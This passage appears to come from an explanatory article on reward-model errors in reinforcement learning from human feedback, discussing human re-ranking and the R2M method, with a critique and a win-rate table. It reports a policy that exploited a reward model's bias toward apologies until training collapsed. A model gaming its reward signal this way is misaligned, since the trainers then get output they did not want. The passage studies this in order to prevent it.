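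Bounding the reward doesn't change which output best-of-n selects. It also can't correct a reward model that consistently gives higher scores to the wrong kind of output, since that output will still score close to 1.

### Renewing the comparisons

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. During reinforcement learning, the policy began to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

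The most direct remedy is to have people rank the current policy's outputs and train the reward model on the new rankings. Suppose an apologetic response scores 3 higher than a direct answer, but a reader prefers the direct answer. The logistic loss then pushes the two scores toward the reader's preference with 95% of its maximum gradient. The original rankings may have contained few pairs like this, because the earlier policy rarely apologised. The limit derived by Aouad and colleagues doesn't apply to pairs chosen this way.

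Each update to the reward model requires new rankings and more training, and the policy then changes again. The new rankings also arrive only after the policy has started to exploit an error, and they can't correct the labellers' own errors, such as rewarding copied sentences.

Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, updates the scorer at every training step without new human labels. It gives the scorer the policy's hidden states, which are numbers the policy computes as it processes a response. After each policy update, R2M trains the scorer with the logistic loss, using the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preference pair. It updates only the scoring layer and the component that reads the hidden states, which adds little computation. Huang and colleagues consider the computation needed to retrain the whole scorer at each step prohibitive.

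The danger is that the scorer supplies its own labels. If it gives an apology the highest score, the new pair trains it to score apologies highly. A second term in the loss may make this worse. Huang and colleagues intend it to widen the gaps between scores, but the printed formula first divides the scores by their standard deviation, so doubling every gap leaves the term unchanged. The term instead favours a single response that scores far above the rest, which could be the apology.

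R2M nevertheless did well in experiments. The table compares it with a fixed scorer and with a scorer that updated only its scoring layer, using its own labels but no hidden states. It gives the win rates of the final policies against reference responses, with language models as judges:

| Scorer during training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
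| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating only the scoring layer improved dialogue slightly but made summaries considerably worse. The hidden states seem to matter, since replacing them with random noise reduced R2M's win rate on dialogue to 25.4%. The scorer's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after training with R2M, so training on its own labels did not simply reinforce its errors.

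Huang and colleagues also prove that R2M has a lower upper bound on scoring error than an ordinary scorer, but its actual error may not be lower. The win rates compare finished policies, so we can't tell from them whether R2M prevented a decline in true reward or just gave the policy a better scorer from early on.
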